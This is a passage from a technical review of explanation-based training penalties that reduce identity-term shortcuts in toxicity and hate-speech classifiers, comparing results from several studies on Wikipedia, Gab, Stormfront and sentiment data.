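*Belief-Sim* (2026) is a better counterexample because it tests larger models after training. Its Llama, Qwen and Mistral models predict how susceptible different groups of people are to misinformation. When only the output layer was trained, removing or altering a shortcut feature almost never changed the predicted label. When the whole model was trained, the label changed more often, in up to 11% of cases for Qwen on one dataset. Reliance on shortcuts therefore depends on how developers adapt a model as well as on its size.

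There is less evidence on whether importance scores can find shortcuts in these models. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, scored a language model's internal features instead of its input words. They obtained the features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal vectors into parts that are easier to interpret. On pairs of texts that differed by a known change in sentiment, the scores identified inserted sentiment with an AUC of 0.79. For deleted sentiment, the AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

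## Wikipedia toxicity: setting the importance of identity words to zero

Once researchers have a list of suspect words, they need a way to train a model not to rely on them. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) proposed an early form of the penalty. A person marks the parts of each input that should not matter, and the training loss includes the squared gradients of the model's output with respect to those parts. One test used images of handwritten digits with a grey square in a corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network reached 55% accuracy on the test images with ordinary training and roughly 96% with the penalty, which matched its accuracy on images without squares.

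Ross and colleagues shrank the gradients of irrelevant parts of the input instead of enlarging those of relevant parts, because nobody knows in advance how large the relevant gradients should be. In 2019, Liu and Avci applied the same idea to words, using integrated gradients (IG) instead of plain gradients. They tried both shrinking the attributions of irrelevant words and enlarging those of relevant words.

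### The explanation loss

For a comment whose words have IG scores $\phi_i$ for the toxic label, the explanation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} = \sum_i (\phi_i - t_i)^2,$$

where $t_i$ is the target score for word $i$. Identity terms have a target of 0. For every word outside the list, the target equals the word's current score, so the word adds nothing to the loss.

Liu and Avci tried powers of ten for $\lambda$, the weight of the explanation loss, and chose one million, which gave the best F1 score on held-out comments. At that setting, an identity term with a score of only 0.001 adds 1 to the total loss. The classification loss reaches 1 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 37%, so the penalty almost forbids nonzero scores for identity terms.

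Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the two losses are about the same size, rather than choosing it by validation accuracy, since shortcuts usually work on the validation data too. Selecting $\lambda$ by F1 did no harm in the Wikipedia case, probably because a strong penalty barely reduced the classifier's performance on ordinary comments.

The penalty does not change the word embeddings directly, because Liu and Avci treat the embeddings along the IG path as constants when they differentiate the explanation loss. They do this partly because differentiating through the construction of the path would break the axioms that IG satisfies. It also avoids second derivatives, which are slow to compute and would be needed because IG already contains a gradient with respect to the embeddings.

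The embeddings still change, because the penalty changes the later layers and the classification loss keeps adjusting the embeddings to fit them. In the ordinary classifier, the nearest neighbours of "gay" were mostly swear words. After training with the penalty, the nearest neighbour was the padding symbol that fills up short comments, and others included "tweaking" and "heartening".

### Results on comments and templates

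The classifier was a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors over runs of two, three or four words and keeps each detector's strongest response. Liu and Avci trained it on 95,692 Wikipedia comments, of which 9.7% were toxic. Labelling every comment non-toxic would be about 90% accurate, so F1 is more informative than accuracy here. With 50 points on each IG path, the penalty lengthened training from 1 minute to 30. Using 10 points cut this to 6 minutes.

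They compared the penalty with two simpler corrections. *Reweighting* multiplied the classification loss by ten on comments containing identity terms. *Token replacement* swapped every identity term for the same placeholder. They also took a classifier that had finished ordinary training and trained it with the penalty for two more passes through the data.

The table gives averages over five runs. The last three columns come from template sentences. The final column is computed like the false positive rate difference (FPRD), but from toxic sentences that the classifier misses.

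| Training | Accuracy | F1 | Template AUC | FPRD | Missed-toxicity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.955 | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Reweighting | 0.957 | 0.739 | 0.850 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| Token replacement | 0.939 | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Penalty throughout | 0.958 | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Penalty added afterwards | 0.955 | 0.720 | 0.925 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

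The penalty almost eliminated the differences in predicted toxicity between identity terms. The toxicity probability of "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141, while that of "I am straight" rose from 0.085 to 0.144. Accuracy rose from 0.955 to 0.958, but Liu and Avci report a variance of up to 0.012 between runs, so it is safer to conclude only that the penalty did not reduce accuracy.

Token replacement has a perfect FPRD by construction, since "I am gay" and "I am straight" become the same sentence, but it lowered F1 from 0.728 to 0.607. Liu and Avci suggest that the placeholder discards useful information along with the bias, and they describe their own method as a softer form of removal. Reweighting made the model rely more on the shortcut, raising the average IG score of "gay" from 0.272 to 0.353. This is unsurprising, because most of the training comments containing "gay" are toxic, and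 giving all comments with the word ten times the weight leaves that proportion unchanged.

The penalty reduced the average score of "gay" to 0.000, but this is weak evidence by itself because training minimised that score directly. The templates are a better check, although they test only the kind of error that the penalty targets. The change was much smaller on real comments that mention identity terms. False alarms fell from 1.1% to 0.8% of these comments, missed toxic comments rose from 5.7% to 5.8%, and F1 rose only from 0.692 to 0.697. Most of the classifier's mistakes on these comments were missed toxicity, which a penalty on identity terms does little to fix.

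It may even make some of these mistakes more likely. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their classifier ignores an identity term even when the writer uses it as an insult. They also note that someone has to supply the list of terms, which gives the method the same weaknesses as a blacklist.

### The same penalty on BERT

A later test on a larger model had more mixed results. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT on 8,000 comments from Civil Comments, a large collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Each comment mentioned either Black or white people, and they penalised the IG scores of the words naming those groups. With one version of the penalty, the gap between the two groups' false negative rates fell from 8.9 percentage points to 2.1, while accuracy fell by one point. The gap between their false positive rates rose from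 1.0 point to 3.3, even though Wang and colleagues chose a separate penalty strength for each measure.

The near-perfect FPRD on Wikipedia templates may therefore not carry over to other models and real comments. The starting points also differ, since BERT's false positive gap was already small, so there was little to correct.

Wang and colleagues also examined whether importance scores still reveal biased predictions after this kind of training. IG became less reliable for checking models trained with gradient-based penalties, but occlusion remained useful.

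The IG penalty also needs so much time and memory that Wang and colleagues tried it only on BERT and only for race. Just computing IG scores for a model with 4 billion parameters took about 102 gigabytes of memory, compared with 20 for input times gradient.

### Raising the importance of toxic words

Liu and Avci also used the explanation loss to help a classifier that has few training examples. They listed known toxic words, set their target importance to 1 instead of 0, and trained on small fractions of the Wikipedia data. One per cent of the data is about 960 comments, of which only about 90 would be toxic.

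With 5% of the data, the average IG score of "moron" was 0.002 after ordinary training and 0.462 with the penalty. At both 1% and 5% of the data, test accuracy was much higher with the penalty. The advantage shrank as the data grew, because ordinary training was then enough for the classifier to learn the toxic words.

However, most of the performance came from the word list itself. A rule that flags any comment containing a listed word outperformed both classifiers when labelled data were scarcest, and the classifiers overtook it only with more data.

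A target of 1 is also unrealistic for many comments. Because of completeness, the IG scores in a comment cannot total more than 1. If two listed words in a comment both score 1, the remaining words must total −1 or less. The target pushes scores upwards but is not a measure of how much each word should matter. Ross and colleagues penalised only irrelevant parts of the input because of this difficulty.

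### Whether zero is the right target

Setting a word's importance to zero assumes that the word should have no influence on the prediction. Bansal and Sharma (2023) argue in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* that many features should have some influence, but less than the model gives them. For example, a rating of "8/10" can mislead a classifier when the rest of a film review is clearly negative. When the rest is ambiguous, the rating is helpful, and ignoring it would cause errors.

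They propose using the feature's causal effect on the label as the target. Let $X$ be the rest of the text, and let $g(X,1)$ and $g(X,0)$ be the true probabilities of the label with and without the feature. The effect is the average difference,

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_X\big[g(X,1) - g(X,0)\big],$$

and the penalty on a classifier $f$ is

$$\big(f(X,1) - f(X,0) - \tau\big)^2.$$

The difference $f(X,1) - f(X,0)$ is essentially an occlusion score, so this is an explanation loss with $\tau$ as its target.

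The difficulty is estimating $\tau$ from data that contain the spurious correlation. A classifier $\hat g$ trained on those data will tend to exaggerate the effect. Bansal and Sharma therefore add a correction based on the classifier's errors:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[\hat g(X_i,1) - \hat g(X_i,0)\big] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \alpha_i\,\big(Y_i - \hat g(Z_i)\big).$$

Here $Z_i$ is the complete text, $Y_i$ is its label, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight that is positive for texts with the feature and negative for texts without it. The weights are largest in magnitude for texts where the feature's presence or absence is surprising. For the word "kill", a comment that would be violent without the word had a weight of about 1.8, while a comment where "kill" was less expected had a weight of about 6.1. Unusual cases get more weight because they help separate the effect of "kill" from the effect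 of the violent language around it.

The usual weight for a text with the feature is 1 divided by the probability of finding the feature in that context. If a word has a 1% chance of appearing, a text containing it would get a weight of 100, and a few such texts could dominate the estimate. Bansal and Sharma avoid this division by training a model to produce the weights directly.

They tested the estimate with an artificial feature whose true effect was 0.5 and which broke its usual pattern in only 1% of texts. With BERT, the estimate's error was 0.01, compared with 0.20 for the uncorrected classifier and 0.47 for the usual weights. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the error was 0.16, barely below the uncorrected classifier's 0.17.

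### Zero against an estimated effect

Bansal and Sharma describe the penalty but ran their main experiments with extra training examples, which they found easier to optimise. They copied each text with the feature added or removed, and changed the labels of just enough copies to reproduce the target effect. Suppose half of the comments without "kill" are harmless and the estimated effect is 0.16. They would then add "kill" to a copy of each comment and relabel 32% of the harmless copies as toxic, which raises the toxic share by 16 percentage points. If the target effect is zero, every copy keeps its original label.

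One experiment used the word "kill" in toxicity data, resampled to strengthen its correlation with the label. The other used ratings of 7, 8 or 9 in film reviews. The test texts fall into four groups, by label and by whether the feature is present. The group average in the table weights these groups equally, so failures on the rarer combinations clearly lower it. All figures are accuracies for BERT, in per cent.

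| Training | "Kill": all texts | "Kill": group average | Ratings: all texts | Ratings: group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.4 | 65.2 | 89.0 | 56.3 |
| Feature deleted from the text | 78.4 | 66.0 | 78.7 | 76.8 |
| Target of zero | 78.9 | 65.9 | 89.3 | 68.0 |
| Target of the estimated effect | 79.7 | 66.3 | 89.4 | 63.4 |

For "kill", the estimated effect was a slightly better target than zero, by less than one point over three runs. For ratings, the two targets gave practically the same overall accuracy, but zero gave a clearly better group average. On negative reviews that contained a high rating, accuracy was 6% with ordinary training, 15% with the estimated effect and 33% with zero. Deleting the ratings raised this accuracy to 79% but lowered overall accuracy by ten points, because the rating agrees with the label in most of the test reviews.

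These results give only limited support to the objection to setting importance to zero. The original example also remains unsolved. $\tau$ is a single average, so the penalty pushes the influence of "8/10" towards the same value in every review, whether the rest of the text is clear or ambiguous.

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, trained classifiers with a penalty that pushed a feature's effect on predictions towards its estimated effect on the label. In most comparisons, these classifiers' predictions changed least when the spurious feature changed, and their accuracy was similar to that of ordinary training. But the estimated effects drifted towards the spurious correlation as it grew stronger. On tweets labelled for sentiment, the author's race should have an effect of about zero. The estimates were 0.01 and 0.02 when race and sentiment were unrelated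 in the data, but 0.31 and 0.37 when they matched in 99% of tweets.

Kumar and colleagues argue that the method tolerates such errors as long as it ranks genuine features far enough above spurious ones. Their proof covers a simple linear model with a different penalty, which shrinks a feature's weight more when its estimated effect is smaller.

Even a perfect estimate of an identity term's effect on the toxicity label could be the wrong training target, because the annotators who gave the labels may be biased. In Civil Comments, Bansal and Sharma estimated an effect of 0.22 for "gay", compared with 0.15 for "racist", and they interpret the figure for "gay" as a possible sign of annotator bias. Training a classifier towards 0.22 would preserve any such bias. They recommend that developers set the target to zero when fairness requires it.

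## Gab and Stormfront hate speech: penalising identity words in BERT

Hate speech is rare in most online text, so researchers who need many examples search by keyword or collect posts from sites where it is common. Words that name social groups then appear unusually often in hateful posts, so a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of hate, as with the Wikipedia comments. Kennedy and colleagues measured this shortcut in BERT and tried to remove it with a penalty on the words' sampling and occlusion (SOC) scores.

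### Posts from Gab and Stormfront

Gab is a social network with a high rate of hate speech and many far-right users. *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of 27,665 posts from the site, each labelled by at least three annotators. For the classifier, posts labelled "human degradation" or "calls for violence" counted as hateful.

The annotators often disagreed. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A measure that adjusts for how rare hateful posts are gives 0.67. Annotators disagreed more over posts about groups that English text associates less with warmth and competence, and a BERT classifier trained on the corpus produced more false positives and false negatives on posts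 about these groups. Some false positives may therefore come from the labels, which a penalty on word importance does not change.

Kennedy and colleagues' test set also makes their classifiers score higher than they would on ordinary Gab posts. About 8% of the training posts are hateful, compared with 23% of the test posts. Precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, tends to rise with the share of hateful posts in the test data. Plain BERT reached an F1 of 67.9% on this test set, whereas *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) reports 57.3% for BERT when the test posts came from the whole corpus.

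The second source was Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018) provides the data. Its annotators labelled single sentences and could read the surrounding text first if they chose. The training set has 7,896 sentences, of which 13% are hateful.

### Finding the identity words

Kennedy and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a type of linear model, to the Gab data and picked 25 identity words by hand from the features with the largest weights. Most of the words name groups, such as "muslim", "jews", "whites" and "transgender", but the list also includes "race", "religion" and "allah".

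They then removed random subsets of these words from the linear model's input. With all 25 removed, the model wrongly flagged far fewer news passages, but its F1 on Gab fell from 59.6% to 53.4%. The words evidently cause false alarms but also help the model detect hate speech on Gab.

For BERT, Kennedy and colleagues averaged each word's SOC score over the Gab test posts. Many of the 20 highest-scoring words were slurs, as they would be in a sound classifier. But five were listed words ("jews", "islam", "homosexuality", "mexican" and "muslim"), and two more, "mosques" and "muhammad", were not on the list.

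The ranking also included "Nihon" (a Japanese name for Japan), "niro" and "nitrous", which start with the same two letters as the top-ranked slur. BERT splits uncommon words into fragments, so the model had probably learned to react to the fragment "ni". Someone compiling a list of identity terms would be unlikely to include "nitrous".

The New York Times test set, which measures false alarms outside the two forums, has 12,500 passages balanced across the 25 words. Nobody labelled them, and Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that some may quote hate speech. In the notes to their published code, they say they have no right to release the passages, but they give one example, which describes criticism of the "austere, almost harsh" form of Islam dominant in Saudi Arabia.

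BERT trained on Gab wrongly flagged 22% of the passages, hardly fewer than the linear model's 24%, so its ability to read context helped little. The training loss may have contributed, because it gave each hateful post ten times the weight of a harmless one. This compensates for the rarity of hateful posts, but it also makes a classifier more likely to flag doubtful cases.

Some detectors still make the same mistake. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested detectors on text written by language models. Among texts about gay people, Google's Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hateful but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. The detectors' false alarms included a text that began "Gay people are awesome".

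Large language models used as classifiers seem to depend less on the identity word alone. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group, but 8 of its 13 errors on these statements involved reclaimed slurs. When the wording was the same for every group, the differences in false alarms mostly disappeared, although differences in missed hate speech remained.

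### The penalty

For each listed word in a post, Kennedy and colleagues add $\lambda$ times its squared SOC score to the classification loss. The scores are in log-odds because they come from the difference between BERT's raw outputs for "hate" and "not hate". A score of 2 means that masking the word lowers the probability of hate from, say, 80% to about 35%. That score adds 0.4 to the loss at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 4 at $\lambda = 1$. Log-odds have no upper limit, so another strong word in the post is less likely to hide the shortcut than it was in the toy classifier.

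The SOC penalty is faster than one on integrated gradients (IG) because SOC needs only extra runs of the model on altered texts. To save more time, Kennedy and colleagues used 5 sampled replacements per word during training, compared with 20 when they analysed finished models. One pass through the Gab data took 5 minutes for BERT without a penalty, about 13 with a penalty on plain occlusion and about 20 with the SOC penalty. Liu and Avci's IG penalty had multiplied training time by 30 on a much smaller network.

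The table compares plain BERT with four treatments. Values are percentages averaged over ten runs, with standard deviations after ±. News accuracy is the share of New York Times passages that the classifier does not flag.

| Training | Gab: precision | Gab: recall | Gab: F1 | Gab: news accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 69.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 ± 3.1 | 77.8 ± 4.8 |
| Identity words deleted | 67.6 | 60.1 | 63.4 ± 3.1 | 89.8 ± 3.8 |
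| Occlusion penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 60.6 | 69.7 | 64.1 ± 3.2 | 89.4 ± 4.3 |
| Weak SOC penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 70.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 83.2 ± 5.0 |
| Strong SOC penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 64.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 ± 2.5 | 90.1 ± 2.6 |

Dawson (2020), in *Context Reduces Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection Algorithms*, an article from the researchers' university, describes an improvement from 77% to 90% as accuracy at telling hate from non-hate. The improvement was actually in accuracy on news passages that contain no hate speech, and it came from the strong penalty. The weak penalty gave the best F1 but removed less than half as many false alarms on news as the strong one.

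The strong penalty's gain of 12.3 points in news accuracy is about seven times its standard error across runs, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The weak penalty's gain of 1.6 points in F1 on Gab is only about one and a half times its standard error, and the strong penalty's loss of 1.2 points is just as uncertain. It is therefore safer to conclude that the SOC penalty roughly preserved F1 than that it improved it.

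The strong penalty is better than deleting the identity words if missed hate speech is the main concern. Its recall is 9 points higher, so it catches about 35 more of the 372 hateful test posts, and its accuracy on news is about the same.

But the strong penalty lowered precision on Gab. The averages imply that plain BERT wrongly flagged about 107 of the 1,214 harmless Gab posts in the test set, and BERT with the strong penalty about 143. False alarms thus fell by more than half on news but rose by about a third on Gab, so a Gab moderator could not judge the penalty by news accuracy alone.

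The model trained with the occlusion penalty had almost the same accuracy on news as the one trained with the strong SOC penalty, but a lower F1. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that SOC leaves the model freer to use an identity word together with its context, because the SOC score averages over different neighbouring words. They tried only one strength of the occlusion penalty, and a weaker one might have balanced news accuracy and F1 better.

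### Stormfront and the exchange of test sets

For Stormfront, the researchers penalised only the ten listed words that were also among the top features of a linear model trained on that forum. They used 5,000 news passages containing those words.

| Training | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: news accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 55.4 ± 2.9 | 92.3 ± 4.1 |
| Identity words deleted | 54.6 ± 1.7 | 92.5 ± 3.4 |
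| Occlusion penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 53.8 ± 1.3 | 95.4 ± 2.3 |
| Weak SOC penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 55.6 ± 1.1 | 93.9 ± 3.6 |
| Strong SOC penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 55.0 ± 1.1 | 95.4 ± 2.0 |

After training on Stormfront, plain BERT left 92.3% of these passages unflagged, so there was much less to fix than after training on Gab. The linear model left only 66.8% unflagged, so BERT clearly benefited from reading context. It is unclear why context helped after training on Stormfront but not after training on Gab.

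Kennedy and colleagues also tested each classifier on the other forum. When they trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront, the strong SOC penalty lowered F1 from 42.8% to 39.2%. When they trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab, it raised F1 from 53.8% to 56.8%, but the runs varied so much that this gain may be due to chance. The loss on Stormfront is easier to explain, because identity words are associated with hateful posts on both forums, and a classifier penalised for using them loses a useful cue.

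### Which words became more important

After training with the penalty, none of the five identity words remained in the top 20. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking and "jews" fell 773. Slurs remained at the top, and the new entries included "traitor", "infection", "poisoned", "rotting" and "destroys". Kennedy and colleagues see this as a sign that the model had learned from the context of the identity words, because hate speech often compares people to disease or accuses them of treachery.

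That reading fits many of the new words, but not all. "Stayed" rose by 5,606 places, more than any other word in the top 20, which also includes "ought" and "alive". These words may occur in so few test posts that their high averages are accidental, or the model may have replaced its old shortcuts with new ones. "Mosques", "muhammad" and "nitrous" also fell by hundreds of places, although none of them was on the list. This could mean that the penalty also reduced reliance on related words, but ranks can differ between any two training runs, and Kennedy and colleagues do not report how much they vary without a penalty.

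The penalty doesn't help with posts whose meaning depends on background knowledge. One Gab user recalls that Donald Trump was criticised for insulting Haiti, El Salvador and Africa, and adds that Trump was only telling the truth. A classifier has to connect the post's two sentences to recognise it as hateful, and Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that their models cannot do this.

### The reproduction study

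Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiments with code based on the original. The table lists each average from Kennedy and colleagues, followed by the reproduced one.

| Training | Gab: F1 | Gab: news accuracy | Stormfront: news accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 67.9 / 60.1 | 77.8 / 70.5 | 92.3 / 91.9 |
| Identity words deleted | 63.4 / 57.8 | 89.8 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 93.5 |
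| Occlusion penalty | 64.1 / 56.5 | 89.4 / 90.2 | 95.4 / 92.6 |
| Weak SOC penalty | 69.5 / 64.2 | 83.2 / 74.6 | 93.9 / not reported |
| Strong SOC penalty | 66.7 / not reported | 90.1 / not reported | 95.4 / 90.9 |

Purohit and colleagues conclude that they confirmed the improvements on Stormfront, but in their results news accuracy was slightly lower with the strong penalty than with plain BERT. They say they could not confirm that, on Gab, the SOC penalty's main advantage over deleting words is higher recall. Yet recall was 66.2% with the weak SOC penalty and 56.0% with the words deleted, a slightly larger difference than in the original paper. They rejected the claim because precision, recall and F1 were all lower than in the original paper, but the claim is about the difference between the two treatments.

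The reproduction therefore supports the general pattern on Gab. The weak SOC penalty again had the best F1 and a modest gain on news, while deletion and the occlusion penalty again had much larger gains on news and lower F1. Purohit and colleagues report no results for the strong SOC penalty on Gab, the setting that produced the 90% figure, and say they lacked the time for more SOC runs.

They also tried the method on a collection of tweets. F1 rose from 51.6% for plain BERT to 66.4% with the strong SOC penalty and 69.1% with the occlusion penalty, far larger gains than in any other experiment with this method. They don't explain the improvement, and they report no news accuracy for these models, so we can't tell whether it was related to reliance on identity words.

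### Whether the repair survives further training

Developers often fine-tune someone else's classifier on their own data. If the bias correction survived fine-tuning, they could benefit from it without applying the penalty themselves. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested this with RoBERTa, which is similar to BERT in size and design. They trained it on one dataset with an occlusion penalty on the 25 identity words, replaced its output layer, and fine-tuned it on a second dataset without any penalty.

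The table shows results on the second dataset. The first number in each pair is the false positive rate difference (FPRD) on template sentences, where lower is better, and the second is news accuracy in per cent. In the first column, the two datasets are random halves of the Gab data.

| Training | Gab, then more Gab | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second dataset only, no penalty | 21.5 / 68.6 | 20.0 / 72.1 | 11.5 / 73.1 |
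| Both datasets, no penalty | 17.7 / 75.4 | 14.0 / 66.7 | 8.3 / 77.0 |
| Both datasets, penalty on the first | 10.0 / 81.4 | 12.2 / 75.3 | 6.9 / 81.2 |
| Second dataset only, with penalty | 4.8 / 84.1 | 4.2 / 81.2 | 3.8 / 83.7 |

Training on an additional dataset reduces the FPRD even without a penalty, so the fair comparison is between the second and third rows. When both datasets came from Gab, more than half of the achievable improvement in FPRD remained. When they came from different forums, the difference was small compared with the spread between runs. Even with both datasets from Gab, FPRD on real Gab posts fell only from 37.4 to 34.3, whereas a penalty on the second dataset reduced it to 18.7.

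Applying the penalty directly reduced false alarms more, but it lowered F1 on the full Gab data from 49.6% to 43.4%, a much larger loss than Kennedy and colleagues had found with BERT. The model trained with the penalty only on Stormfront kept an F1 of 49.9%. A far simpler method, which sets the embeddings of the identity words to zero before fine-tuning, matched the direct penalty on F1 and news accuracy, though its FPRD on templates was almost three times as high.

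Jin and colleagues looked for an explanation in the gradients. When training reaches a minimum of the combined loss, the gradients of the classification loss and the penalty cancel. If both are large, the penalty is preventing the model from using a shortcut that would still reduce the classification loss, whereas if both are close to zero, the model fits the labels without the shortcut. In the corrected models, the importance of identity words started low, changed little during further fine-tuning, and had a small gradient, which is consistent with the second possibility.

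Jin and colleagues froze the corrected layers and trained only the new output layer, but this did not consistently make the repair last longer. News accuracy rose from 75.3% to 84.5% when the second dataset was Gab but fell from 81.2% to 64.6% when it was Stormfront, and F1 fell in both cases. They suggest that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the new task and so relies on simple correlations.

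The correction was also unreliable after fine-tuning when the first stage addressed more than one bias. Jin and colleagues added a set of tweets to the Stormfront data and penalised words in the tweets that are typical of African American English, since toxicity classifiers often flag harmless text in that dialect. After fine-tuning on Gab, this model's news accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 72.4% for a model trained on the same data without penalties. When they swapped Gab and Stormfront, the penalties raised news accuracy from 77.1% to 83.7%. Jin and colleagues advise developers to measure bias again after fine-tuning, even if they start from a corrected model.

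## Human rationales: does the penalty change what the model relies on?

A fixed word list gives a word such as "immigrants" the same target in every text, whether or not the word is relevant to that text's label. Human rationales avoid this because annotators mark the relevant words in each training text separately. The model gets no rationales after training, so the penalty has to change which words the model relies on in unmarked texts.

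Most studies compute the loss on attention weights, which add up to 1 over a text. If an annotator marked $k$ of the $n$ words, the target $t_i$ is $1/k$ for each marked word and 0 for the others. A common choice of loss is the mean absolute error,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |\phi_i - t_i|.$$

Suppose an annotator marks two words in a ten-word review and the model spreads its attention evenly. The attention weight on each marked word is then 0.4 below its target and the weight on each of the others is 0.1 above, so the loss is 0.16.

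### Better results on unfamiliar data

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest comparison that supports the method, *ER-TEST*. They trained BigBird, a model of about BERT's size that accepts longer texts, on short film reviews (SST-2) and on NLI sentence pairs (e-SNLI). They computed the explanation loss on input times gradient, the attention weights in the model's top layer, or scores from UNIREX, a separate model trained to produce them. They tried six loss functions, with three training runs for each setting.

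The sentiment tests used three unfamiliar collections of reviews, and the NLI tests used one other dataset, MNLI. The sentiment models were also tested on reviews that people had edited slightly to change their meaning. A model passes on a review only if it labels the original and every edited version correctly. The table gives results for the mean absolute error, in per cent, as F1 for NLI, the pass rate for edited reviews and accuracy for the rest.

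| Loss computed on | SST-2 | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | Edited reviews | e-SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 73.9 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Input times gradient | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 81.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Top-layer attention | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 81.3 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| UNIREX | 94.7 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 94.5 | 76.3 | 73.3 | 44.2 |

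The penalty made almost no difference on SST-2 itself. With attention or input times gradient, it raised accuracy on all three unfamiliar collections. The size of these gains is uncertain, because ordinary training's accuracy on long film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across the three runs. None of the attention penalty's gains on those collections reaches twice its standard error. Its gain on edited reviews is more reliable, at more than two and a half times its standard error. The best result on MNLI, 55.3%, came from a looser loss on input times gradient, which requires only that marked words score higher than unmarked ones.

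Joshi and colleagues also replaced the rationales with two published lists of positive and negative words. With input times gradient, models trained with the lists did as well as those trained with rationales on long film reviews (95.8%) and slightly better on edited reviews (83.5%). On real reviews, marking each text separately therefore added little to what a word list provided. Rationales helped more on template sentences that test specific abilities, such as handling negation or names. Three of the six models trained with rationales made fewer errors there than the ordinary model, compared with one of the six trained with lists.

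Adding rationales to more training texts did not steadily improve accuracy. When the texts were chosen at random, accuracy on long film reviews was 92.4% with rationales on 5% of the training texts, 86.2% at 15%, 89.8% at 50% and 95.5% at 100%. When the 5% were instead the texts with the lowest maximum importance scores from the ordinary model, accuracy was 96.5%.

The researchers also timed crowd workers, who took 110 seconds on average to mark a rationale and 141 seconds to label a review. Starting from 1,000 labelled reviews, 30 minutes of marking, enough for only 16 reviews, led to about the same accuracy as 24 hours of labelling new reviews. Joshi and colleagues suggest that labels from new annotators disrupt training at first, which might explain the slow progress from labelling but not how a model could learn which words matter in general from marks on 16 reviews.

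*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025), a later comparison covering more tasks, applied an attention penalty to four models of about BERT's size on 14 versions of six tasks. The average result improved in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task version, so the penalty was about as likely to hurt as to help. Eight of the 14 versions were artificial tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence contains a person's name, and results on them may be weak evidence about sentiment or hate speech classification.

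The penalty raised BERT's F1 by 14% when recognising arguments about topics absent from its training data, compared with 1% on familiar topics. The other three models showed no such benefit. For hate speech, Kamp and colleagues mostly got better results from marking every word that any annotator had chosen than from marking only the words that all of them had chosen.

### Matching the rationales in one layer

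Ferreira and colleagues used almost the same model and training data as Joshi and colleagues, but with 15 runs per setting, and found smaller gains from an attention penalty. F1 rose from 91.0% to 93.1% on long film reviews and from 94.4% to 95.1% on Yelp, and only the Yelp gain was more than twice its standard error. Much of the improvement came from fewer runs doing badly on unfamiliar data.

Their main question was whether the penalty makes the model rely more on the marked words, so they compared both guided and unguided importance scores with the rationales. They guided three kinds of score:

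- **Top-layer attention** takes the weights that the last layer gives to each position when it updates the marker used for classification. It is a *local* method, since it describes a single layer.
- **Attention rollout** combines the attention weights of all layers, so it is a *global* method.
- **Input times gradient** is also global, because the gradient passes through the whole model.

They used two other global methods, ALTI and DecompX, only for checking. ALTI estimates how much each word contributes to each attention layer and combines these contributions across layers. DecompX splits every vector inside the model into one part per input word and follows the parts to the output.

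The first five columns of the table show the AUC for each importance method. AUC is the probability that a random marked word scores higher than a random unmarked one, so chance is 50. The last three columns show F1. The "constrained" rows come from a stricter form of training, explained below.

| Training | Attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX | SST-2 F1 | Long film reviews F1 | Yelp F1 |
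|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Attention penalty | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| Rollout penalty | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 |
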